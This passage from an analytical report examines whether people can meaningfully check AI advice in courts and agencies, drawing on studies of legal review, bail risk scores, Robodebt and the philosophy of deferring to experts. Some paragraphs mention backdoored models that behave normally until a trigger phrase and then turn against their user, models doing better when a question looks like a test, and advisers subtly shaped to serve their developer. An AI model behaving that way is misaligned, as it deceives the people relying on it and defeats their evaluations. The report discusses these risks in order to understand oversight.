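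They then gave 66 law students an 80-minute training session and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Everyone used the same checklist on twelve cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (about 94% against 88%). They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
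|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and a suit within four years of it | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

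The tool produced statistically significant gains in accuracy only for the requirements in the first three rows, all of which involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Fok and Weld's claim predicts this, because a reviewer can settle such questions quickly with a quote and a page number. Checking the chain of ownership takes more reasoning, since the reviewer has to follow the debt through a series of sales. The tool produced no significant gain in accuracy or speed on that requirement, and both groups caught only half of the six defective chains. Six chains are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the quotes seem to have helped less on this requirement, the only one in the study where reviewers had to follow an argument.

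The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that students without the tool had avoided, so they over-relied on the AI slightly. The averages suggest that they also rejected correct advice in at least two of every hundred decisions. The AI alone was wrong about 7% of the time. If the students had caught more than half of those mistakes and added none, they would have been wrong less than 4% of the time, but they were wrong about 6% of the time.

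Average accuracy could be high even if students missed many defects, because most requirements in most files were met. In evaluations of cases with fatal defects, students with the tool rejected 9 of 11 and students without it rejected 8. The tool made a much bigger difference when a plaintiff had asked for more than the complaint allowed. Students with it caught 17 of 18 such cases, compared with 11 without it. Overall accuracy on that requirement barely changed, however, because students with the tool also rejected slightly more requests that were fine.

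The AI beat the unaided students by only one to nine points on each requirement. The study therefore shows how people review an AI that works like a fast and careful colleague, but little about how they would review an adviser whose reasoning they could not have produced. The students were also new to the work, had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and used the tool for one session, which is too short for them to become complacent. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the court.

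Time may be the larger obstacle. Reviewing 30,000 cases a year takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each, but about 7,000 at the 14 minutes the auditors took. Even if the tool cut the auditors' time by a quarter, the court would still need about two and a half times the hours it has. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that review is real only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the reviewers' available hours. When the work exceeds those hours, review gets worse in predictable ways. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotions leave them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

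### Trusting too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite having evidence that should lead one to reject it. A court clerk shows it if she notices that the file gives a different payment date from the AI's but uses the AI's date anyway. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right. A busy judge handles complex tasks, works under time pressure and has to answer to other people. According to the summary of earlier research in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the first two conditions may increase over-reliance, and the third reduces it.

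In experiments, people both follow incorrect AI advice and ignore correct advice, and the second error is often more common. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, while cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to ignore correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The cadets' training or experience may have made them more skeptical of incorrect advice, but it did not make them noticeably more willing to take correct advice.

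In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third did not, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory algorithms in Dutch childcare benefits had just alerted them to the problem.

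These results count against the idea that officials find a machine's advice especially hard to resist. But people who trust an algorithm as much as they trust a human expert may still trust both too much, and comparing the two can't show whether they do.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The score was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault. The workers could compare it with what they had heard on the call, which the program did not use.

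### Judges and risk scores

Most field evidence on how judges treat advice comes from risk scores, because judges have had these for far longer than language models. The scores predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss court or be arrested again, and most use simple statistical formulas. *Man and Machine* cites a review of six such tools. Given a random defendant who went on to do what the tool was meant to predict and a random one who did not, the tools scored the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

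The first randomized trial in a working court covered 1,891 cases. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, so they could compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found hints that the tool spared some women unnecessarily harsh decisions and made judges stricter with men it rated as risky. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. *Man and Machine* reports that this held for both sexes and across races.

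On its own, the tool made more errors than the judges did, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who would not have reoffended, so the trial is not a case of judges failing to use good advice. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations became no less accurate, so they must have rejected a fair amount of its bad advice. The trial shows that judges can stay accurate when their adviser is slightly worse than they are, whereas this report is about AI that reasons better than the people checking it.

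In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges who often overrode an algorithm's risk score. They used the random assignment of cases to work out whether the overrides helped. About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, as Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman note in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. The other 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had chosen cases at random.

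The successful judges seem to have used better information. According to *Man and Machine*, they were less likely to release defendants whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of behavior before trial. Only about six of the 62 judges were successful, so this explanation is tentative. But it fits the hotline study, in which reviewers also improved on a score by using facts the score left out.

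In Virginia, where judges receive recommendations at sentencing, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the recommendations lost influence over time and that judges departed from them in ways linked to race, giving Black defendants longer sentences. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) had already concluded from earlier studies that people usually judge wrongly when to depart from an algorithm's advice. When people override an adviser that is right more often than they are, their accuracy falls unless they can pick out its mistakes, and most people in these studies could not.

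*Man and Machine* finds no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores. That may well be true, but judges would probably find a well-argued memo harder to disregard than a number. Nobody has run a comparable trial with language models advising judges in real cases.

### Two rulings that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings that contained errors made by AI, nearly all of them easy to check. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley (2025)), the opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that did not appear in the cited sources. It also quoted passages that were not in the cited decisions and reported that courts had denied motions they had granted. On July 20, Judge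 Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that his ruling misquoted a statute and named parties and four other people who were not in the case.

In letters that October, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft his order. Each judge's office normally puts drafts through several rounds of review, including software that checks citations. Both judges wrote that someone had filed an early draft before that review.

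According to the judges, nobody checked for the AI's errors, so these cases do not show that a careful reader missed them. It is unclear whether the judges' usual review would have caught every error. Lawyers on the losing side did check, and Mississippi's raised the errors within three days, while CorMedix's wrote to the court just over three weeks after the opinion. Most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases have no lawyer to check for errors, and neither do people affected by many routine administrative decisions.

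Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches a printed copy of each cited case. The copies should help reviewers catch an invented quotation, but not a relevant case that the draft left out. Someone would still need to compare the draft with the case file to notice that the draft names four people who don't belong in it.

### Robodebt, a flaw that many people noticed

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a government computer system to look for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. The system divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that they had not under-reported or face a demand for repayment. The scheme did not use AI in today's sense, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights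 automation risk* points out, and anyone with a calculator could have followed its reasoning.

Suppose someone was out of work from July to December and claimed benefits, then found a job and earned $26,000 by the following June. The system would spread that income evenly across the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. They had correctly reported earning nothing while unemployed, but they would appear to have concealed $1,000 a fortnight. Many people on benefits have irregular incomes, so this error was bound to be common. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

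The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes legal advice from 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The 2015 proposal to ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined it and found it consistent with the law. The Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

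Tribunal members caught the flaw as well. The University of Sydney (2023) described 220 first-level rulings against the scheme. The tribunal heard those cases in private, and the government never filed an appeal, which would have made the rulings public. According to The Canberra Times, in August 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice that averaging was impermissible, but nobody finalized or acted on the advice. The government stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

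Many reviewers understood the error, so there was no competence gap here. The error still lasted more than four years, because these reviewers could not stop the scheme and some of the people with the power to stop it had been misled. The Ombudsman's review is the most worrying part for anyone who hopes that an independent body will catch an AI's errors. The Ombudsman had the power to investigate, and the flaw was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, but the Ombudsman depended on officials for the documents that would have exposed it.

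Robodebt also removed reviewers. Staff had previously investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records, and The Conversation describes how the scheme reduced that work. A caseworker looking at the payslips would probably have noticed that someone had started work in January.

### Displays designed for checking

Nielsen and colleagues argue that courts pay too little attention to how an AI's answer appears on screen. A chat window shows one fluent answer, so users can't see how much it might change if they asked again. Seeing any single answer, even a poor one, can pull a person's own estimate towards it. The researchers propose showing several answers side by side, highlighting where they agree or differ, and keeping a record so that others can repeat the exercise. Variation between answers would warn a judge that the AI's answer was uncertain, but a model can also give the same disputed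 answer every time, as the car-accident rulings showed.

They make a similar argument about long documents. A summary may leave out the one paragraph that matters without the reader knowing. If software instead highlights important sentences in the full text, the reader can still see the rest. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality.

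A display can also change reviewers' decisions without helping them find the AI's errors. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 members of the public make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how ethnically biased the AI might be. Participants were less biased by sex and ethnicity with the charts than when they decided alone. But the researchers had generated the bias figures at random, so no participant could have used them to tell which recommendations were biased. The charts seem to have made people more careful in general, which is still useful.

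Workflow matters as much as layout. Some US judges decide before the AI drafts the ruling, but this has its own drawback. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided first and then had a model write the justification. According to the study, such judges can easily overlook errors in reasoning that supports their decision. A judge might do better to ask the AI for the best argument against her ruling, because she would be motivated to find its mistakes.

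### Errors that are hard to see

As AI advisers improve, reviewers will see fewer errors, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely occur. Naito expects much of the saving in review time to come from reviewers checking less. Suppose an adviser writes 1,000 memos with errors in 10% of them, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Then 20 get through. If a better adviser makes errors in only 2% of memos, but reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20% of them, 16 get through. These rates are invented, but they show how cutting the adviser's error rate by four-fifths could cut the number of uncaught errors by only one-fifth.

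The known catch rates also come from errors that people can recognize. In the default-judgment study, an answer counted as wrong if it conflicted with the majority of three law students. This is reasonable for an address or a date. But if the AI had made a mistake too subtle for any of the students to notice, it would have counted as correct advice. Any test with an answer key written by people can miss such mistakes, and it will miss more of them as the AI becomes better than those people.

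A court might try to estimate how many errors it misses by having two clerks check the same memos separately. Suppose one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second clerk found four of the first clerk's ten, or 40%. If her eight are also 40% of all the errors, there are 20 in total, and since the two clerks found 14 between them, six remain. The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If both clerks find the same ten simple errors, the estimate is that none remain, however many subtle ones they both missed.

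Reviewers who improved on an algorithm usually had information the algorithm lacked. The judge with the trust memo may have such information on some points. She may have watched the daughter testify, while the AI had at most a transcript, so she could reasonably spend her time checking whether the memo's account of the mother's wishes fits what she heard. She has no such advantage on the argument that reconciles the two lines of cases, because the AI has read everything she has read on the subject and probably much more.

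Courts could at least measure which kinds of error their reviewers miss. They could plant errors in practice memos, such as a changed date, an omitted precedent and an inference that does not follow, and record how often clerks catch each kind. Separate rates would be more useful than a single accuracy figure, since a clerk who catches 95% of changed dates may catch very few faulty inferences. But the test's designers could plant only errors that they understood themselves.

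## Trusting an adviser whose reasoning one cannot follow

When an AI adviser makes a mistake too subtle for anyone at the court to recognize, or finds a good argument that merely looks like a mistake, the reviewer has to rely on evidence about the adviser itself. A skeptic could argue that on the most important questions she won't find that evidence either:

1. To know that advice is right, a reviewer must either check its content or have good evidence that the adviser is reliable.
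2. She cannot check the content of advice that exceeds her competence.
3. Evidence that an adviser is reliable has to come from cases whose answers people know independently.
4. The questions that matter most have no independently known answers.

An adviser that does well on questions with known answers might also do well on questions beyond the reviewer's competence. To conclude that the reviewer cannot know such advice is right on the questions that matter most, the skeptic must therefore also assume that accuracy on one kind of question is poor evidence of accuracy on another. Much of the disagreement about AI advice depends on that unstated assumption.

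The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because public decisions rarely require knowledge. A judge in a civil case usually only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not, and an official can reasonably follow advice that is probably better than the alternatives.

### Relying on experts one cannot follow

People constantly rely on reasoning they can't check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a layperson who has not done the research behind a belief, could not do it, cannot assess the evidence and might not even understand it. Hardwig, who had struggled with freshman calculus, was in this position with relativity. He argues that such a belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and research, and they add nothing to the evidence for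 relativity itself. Hardwig found it paradoxical to call such beliefs irrational, because people's beliefs would then become less rational as their society learned more.

One of his examples is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data, and one group spent another 60 analyzing about a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. No one person could have checked the whole experiment, but it would be strange to call physicists irrational for relying on it.

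The experiment is only partly comparable to advice from an AI. Somebody on the team understood each part of it, and Hardwig insists that a chain of people trusting one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If an AI's reasoning is beyond everyone's competence, the chain ends with the AI. A judge then needs some reason to think the AI did the work properly, and she can't rely on the grounds she would have for trusting a physicist, such as a doctorate, a career, and colleagues who would probably notice a fraud.

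Hardwig also concluded that a layperson can raise objections but only an expert is competent to decide whether they are good, which judges may find hard to accept. Suppose the judge with the trust memo thinks of a case that seems to contradict its reconciling principle, and the AI replies that the case depended on an unusual clause. Even if her objection still seems good to her, Hardwig's view implies that she may have to accept that it isn't.

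He allowed exceptions where the layperson has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, described such a case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI asks ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, and it recommends a rule that would suit OpenAI very well.

According to *Experts* (Goldman 2001), the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that a bare assertion gives the listener some reason to accept it, even without evidence about the speaker, at least until a reason for doubt appears. If they are right, the skeptic's first premise is false. Goldman replies that this default reason doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can believe both. Courts are in that position most of the time. If the son's lawyer and the daughter's lawyer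 each file a brief written by an AI, the judge has the same default reason to trust each brief.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't establish whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. In the trust memo, the date of the mother's last amendment is exoteric, and the principle that reconciles the precedents is esoteric. A wrong date would count against the memo, but a correct one would do little to support the principle, because copying dates and reconciling precedents take different abilities. So the skeptic seems right that a reviewer can't directly check the decisive step, even if she can check much of what surrounds it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, also describes it as very unpromising for novices to try to settle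 the issue themselves, because experts have the advantage of training.

Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, how third parties rate them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before. All five change somewhat when the expert is an AI.

A novice who can't follow the arguments of two experts can still see whether each answers the other. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a reply, Goldman takes this as some sign that the first has greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too. Smoothness is even weaker evidence with a language model, which usually writes fluently whether or not it is right. Users may not allow for this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links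 the reasoning that chatbots display to users' impressions that the system knows better than they do, and to their readiness to defer to it.

A second expert's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no support. AI advisers trained on much the same text may resemble those followers.

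Ratings and credentials work for people partly because those who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones. A bar exam tests a small part of what lawyers do, and clients infer the rest. This inference is riskier with an AI. GPT-4.1 decided every South Dakota version of the car-accident case correctly and every Wyoming version incorrectly, which would be odd for a human lawyer. And if an AI surpasses everyone in a field, no one there is qualified to rate its hardest answers, although an auditor could still certify that its developer had tested it properly.

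Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI earns no fees, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) lists freedom from social and economic pressure among its possible advantages over human experts. But the company that trains it does have interests, and Goldhaber warns in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that AI companies would have a strong incentive to make their systems subtly play down catastrophic risks from AI. A reviewer could compare advice from rival companies' AIs, but the companies may well share the same interests when the advice is about how to regulate AI.

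Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. The novice can score some of the expert's past answers because a statement that only experts could assess when it was made (an "esoteric" statement) can become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who knows nothing about engines can likewise see that a car runs again after a mechanic's repair. An official who can't evaluate a model of fuel tax revenue can compare its forecast with what the tax has raised a year later. Specific predictions are better evidence than yes-or-no ones because they are harder to get right by luck.

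Once novices have verified a few experts, those experts can vouch for others whom they have trained or whose work they know. Much of the evidence from credentials and ratings therefore rests on track records, which supports the skeptic's claim that reliability has to be measured against known answers. But the track record need not be the adviser's own. People can trust a new lawyer on the strength of her teachers' records. It is less clear that they can trust a new version of an AI model on the strength of the previous version's record, since retraining may remove some faults and introduce others.

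### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose a court tests an AI adviser on 300 past cases, picked at random from the kind it expects to ask about. The court knows the answers, the AI has not seen them, and the AI gets all 300 right. If its true error rate were 1% or more, it would have had at most about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So the court can be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 1%. After a perfect score, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases.

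This is strong evidence about cases like the 300 but much weaker evidence about others. If 15 of them involved property abroad, a perfect score on those 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18% on such cases. If none involved a forged signature, the test provides almost no evidence about forgery cases. Repeated questions add little evidence, so GPT-5's 200 correct rulings on eight versions of one case are far weaker evidence than 200 correct rulings on different cases would be.

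A representative sample may also be hard to get, because the cases with known answers are often those that were easy to settle, while an AI adviser would be most useful on the rest. An evaluator can test forecasts by asking a model trained on data up to 2021 about 2022, but Shulman pointed out to 80,000 Hours that there is only one history and that many events in it are connected. A model that predicted the 2008 recession would also do well on questions about unemployment, house prices and tax revenue in 2009, so three hundred correct answers to such questions might reflect only one good prediction.

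All of this assumes that the AI behaves the same way in use as in the test. Shulman described how someone could train a model to behave normally until it receives a special phrase or signal, and then, for example, to turn against its user. If the signal never comes up in testing, 30,000 perfect answers would be no more reassuring than 300. A buyer also cannot reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the system. Shulman compared this to Russia or China trying to find every backdoor in Windows, which he thought they were far from able to do.

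A model might also do better on questions that look like a test, even if no one planned it. A court could reduce this risk by scoring the adviser's ordinary work and choosing which cases to score only afterwards, so that nothing distinguishes them in advance. This would not expose a trigger that someone planned to use only in one important case.

### Questions without known answers

Shulman, in effect, answers the skeptic by rejecting the unstated assumption. He proposes testing ways of reasoning on questions whose answers people can find out, then applying the best ones to questions whose answers they can't. A researcher would start with rules such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether one would reach the same conclusion if the political parties involved swapped places, and measure how much each rule improves an AI's accuracy. She would then choose a small,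 simple set of rules, so that nobody could build particular answers into it, and train an AI to deceive people while appearing to follow them. If the AI failed to deceive people, she would have some reason to trust the rules on harder questions.

Rules of this sort can make a big difference. Shulman said that only about half the studies in prestigious scientific journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan and commit to publishing whatever it finds. He said those studies seem to hold up about as often as their statistics imply they should. To test reasoning about bigger questions, he suggested giving an AI only the information available in 1900 and seeing whether it could anticipate quantum mechanics.

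I expect testing an AI on questions with known answers to work best when the hard question resembles the test questions. If an AI with no information from after 2000 accurately forecast the effects of a dozen benefit rules over the next twenty years, an official would have good reason to listen to its forecast for a new rule. The evidence would be much weaker for a question that depends on something the tests didn't cover, such as how people will behave once most of them have their own AI advisers. Goldhaber is enthusiastic about such advisers and expects their answers to be good, but accepts that it might be too hard to validate that they are.

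The skeptic's fourth premise also leaves out the factual parts of important questions. An AI can build a track record on how much electricity bills would rise and whether a rare fish would survive, though not on whether the fish is worth the higher bills. Shulman noted that people who wanted to keep women out of certain professions relied on false claims about how society would suffer, as well as on their values. Correcting such claims can change what people decide even if they still disagree about values.

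### The credentials problem

An eclipse can show that a forecast was right, and a patient who knows no medicine can notice that she has recovered, but no event will show that a value judgment was right. An official who takes an AI's advice to save fish at the cost of higher bills will later see both results, and neither will help her know whether the trade was worth making.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi has called this kind of difficulty the *credentials problem*. Someone who needs a moral expert doesn't know enough about ethics to recognize one or to tell whether the advice is correct. The problem arises even if moral experts exist.

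Knowing moral theory may not be enough to make an AI adviser trustworthy. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that experts need moral theory to counsel non-experts. But two AI advisers could explain equally well what every major theory implies about the fish and then recommend opposite policies. The official would learn a lot from both, but would still have to choose between them.

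Moral realists think that moral questions have objectively right answers. Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raises a puzzle for them: if ethics is a field of inquiry like medicine, why does deferring to an expert seem normal in medicine but suspect in ethics? *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspect for the same reason as deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself. On this explanation, there would be nothing wrong with deferring to an AI that really was a better moral judge. But the official would still have to find out that it was, and the credentials problem makes that hard.

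She can at least test for some faults. If an AI's advice on a protest changes when she swaps the protesters' politics, something is probably wrong with it. Researchers could also adapt Shulman's test by training a model only on texts from before 1700 and asking it about slavery. A model that condemned slavery without much prompting would be impressive. However, the researchers would be marking it against moral opinions common today. A future adviser would be most valuable where those opinions are mistaken, and researchers who marked it the same way would count its correct answers on those questions as errors.

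### The case for deference

Suppose a court has good evidence that its AI adviser is more accurate than its judges on some kind of question. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) proposes a principle of epistemic deference for an extreme version of this situation. Bostrom thought that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics. But a reviewer sees only what the system writes, not what it believes, so she also needs evidence that it is honest. That evidence may be harder to get from a system that could deceive her more skillfully than any person could.

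Shulman expects that an AI with a proven record could acquire real political authority. He imagines a pandemic in which everyone knows that a trusted system, which he calls HonestGPT, recommends buying vaccines in bulk before trials have finished. A politician who takes the advice can point to it if the vaccine fails, and one who ignores it will look much worse if things go wrong. He thinks it may be critical that different parties can verify the system's honesty. The same pressure could also do harm, because an official with good grounds to reject the advice would take a much bigger personal risk by doing so.

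The strongest argument for deferring to the AI is arithmetic. Suppose an AI and a reviewer answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim meets a legal requirement. The reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other.

| Out of 1,000 cases | AI is 95% accurate | AI is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 760 | 792 |
| Only the AI is right | 190 | 198 |
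| Only the reviewer is right | 40 | 8 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 2 |

With the 95% accurate AI, the reviewer and the AI disagree in 230 cases, or 23%, and the AI is right in about 83% of those. With the 99% accurate AI, it is right in about 96% of disagreements. A reviewer who knows only these figures should defer to the AI every time. If she followed her own view whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to her 80%. But if she always defers, the court would get the same results without her review.

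To improve on the AI, she needs a way to tell which disagreements are among the 40 in which she is right. For example, she might override it only when she has watched a witness testify and the AI has only the transcript. Overriding raises accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases she picks. Since the AI is right in 190 disagreements and she is right in 40, the sign she relies on must be nearly five times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. For the 99% accurate AI, it must be about 25 times as likely. This may be why only about a tenth of the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang outperformed their algorithm, which was far less than 95% accurate.

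Her opinion could be useful even if she never overrides the AI. When the two agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. The 230 disagreements contain 40 of the AI's 50 errors, so the court could send only those cases to a specialist. This works less well if the same cases are hard for both, as seems likely. If both were wrong in 30 cases instead of 10, with the same overall accuracy, the disagreements would contain only 20 of the AI's 50 errors, and the AI would be right in about 89% of them.

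### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) defends a very strong form of deference. In Christoph Jäger's summary, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), a person who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all her earlier reasons on the matter. The main argument is again the track record. If the authority is right more often than she is, giving weight to her own reasons will sometimes pull her away from the right answer. Jäger thinks the view has problematic results, and *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that people should neither always replace their own reasons with the authority's belief nor always add that belief to them.

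Lange considers the same view for AI and rejects it. He objects that an AI may have overlooked something the user knows, and that its general success may lead her to assume it has already considered her reasons. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with an AI's unexplained verdict also has no medical grounds for that verdict. Lange thinks users should treat an AI's output as a weighty reason alongside their own.

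In the arithmetic example, a reviewer who replaces her reasons with the AI's answer will be 95% confident in every case. One who adds her own opinion will also side with the AI every time, but she will be almost 99% confident when her opinion matches the AI's and only 83% when it doesn't. The second reviewer knows which cases deserve another look, so Lange seems to have the stronger argument even when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

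He also lists four situations in which a user should withhold or reconsider deference: the question falls outside the area in which someone has validated the AI, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider. Otherwise, he says, she should defer. A reviewer can often recognize these four situations without following the AI's reasoning. The judge with the trust memo could find out that the AI's developer had tested it only on California law, and notice that the mother's trust was subject to Nevada law.

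The last of the four is the hardest to apply. An AI may have considered a point and left it out of the memo because it was irrelevant. Lange suggests that the user can raise the point with the AI and ask for an updated assessment, or weigh it against the AI's conclusion herself. If the AI's conclusion stays the same after the judge tells it that the daughter contradicted herself on the stand, the judge at least knows that it had the information. But she still has to decide whether it gave that information enough weight, and she may be unable to if she can't follow its reasoning.

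Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities in his sense, because their developers have not shown sustained accuracy in a defined area or given users a way to tell when to stop deferring. Some medical imaging systems come close. An AI that answers questions on any area of law would be much further from qualifying, since it would need a separate record of accuracy in each area.

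Deferring also has drawbacks, even when it is justified. Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose the skill they need to notice an error. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, argues that thinking for oneself sometimes benefits other people, even when someone else is at least as well placed to find the answer. This matters particularly in courts, because an AI's track record in law depends partly on judges who reach their own conclusions. Suppose a court scores its AI by how often appeal judges agree with it. If those judges begin to defer to the same AI, its score will rise towards 100%, even if its advice has not improved.

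## Whether an AI's stated reasons can support the check

A judge who defers to a reliable adviser still has to explain her decision to the person who loses, and she usually can't just write that a system with a good track record recommended it. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, treats reasons as part of a fair trial and expects judges to answer any argument that could change the outcome. Agencies in many countries must also explain their decisions. An AI adviser can write reasons in seconds, so a natural proposal is to judge its advice by those reasons, much as an appeal court judges a ruling.

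### Sound, faithful and persuasive reasons

Reasons are *sound* if they are true and support the conclusion, *faithful* if they are the ones that produced the conclusion, and *persuasive* if they convince the reader. An honest and competent colleague's reasons are usually all three, so it is easy to forget that reasons can have some of these properties without the others.

Suppose state law requires a landlord to send a list of damage within 30 days after a tenant leaves, and to return the deposit if he misses that deadline. One landlord sent his list on day 41, and a judge asks an AI adviser for a short ruling. In each row of this table, the AI's reasons have one of the three properties and lack the other two.

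| Property | What the AI writes | What produced the answer | How the judge reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The landlord missed the 30-day limit, so he must return the deposit. | The judge's question hinted that she favored the tenant. | She is unconvinced, because she wrongly believes that the limit doesn't cover furnished apartments. |
| Faithful | The landlord met the 45-day limit, so he may keep the deposit. | The AI misread the limit as 45 days. | She is unconvinced, because she remembers that the limit is 30 days. |
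| Persuasive | Courts forgive short delays, so the landlord may keep the deposit (four polished pages). | The judge's question hinted that she favored the landlord. | She is convinced, because she doesn't know that the state's highest court has rejected this argument. |

If the judge can establish that the reasons are sound, she has made a direct check and doesn't need to know how the AI arrived at them. Knowing whether the AI actually relied on those reasons helps her judge the adviser more than the ruling. An AI that applied the deadline will probably apply it to the next tenant too, while one that followed a hint will follow the next judge's leaning. Her being persuaded by the reasons is evidence that they are sound only if bad reasons would have been less likely to persuade her.

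### Volokh's test

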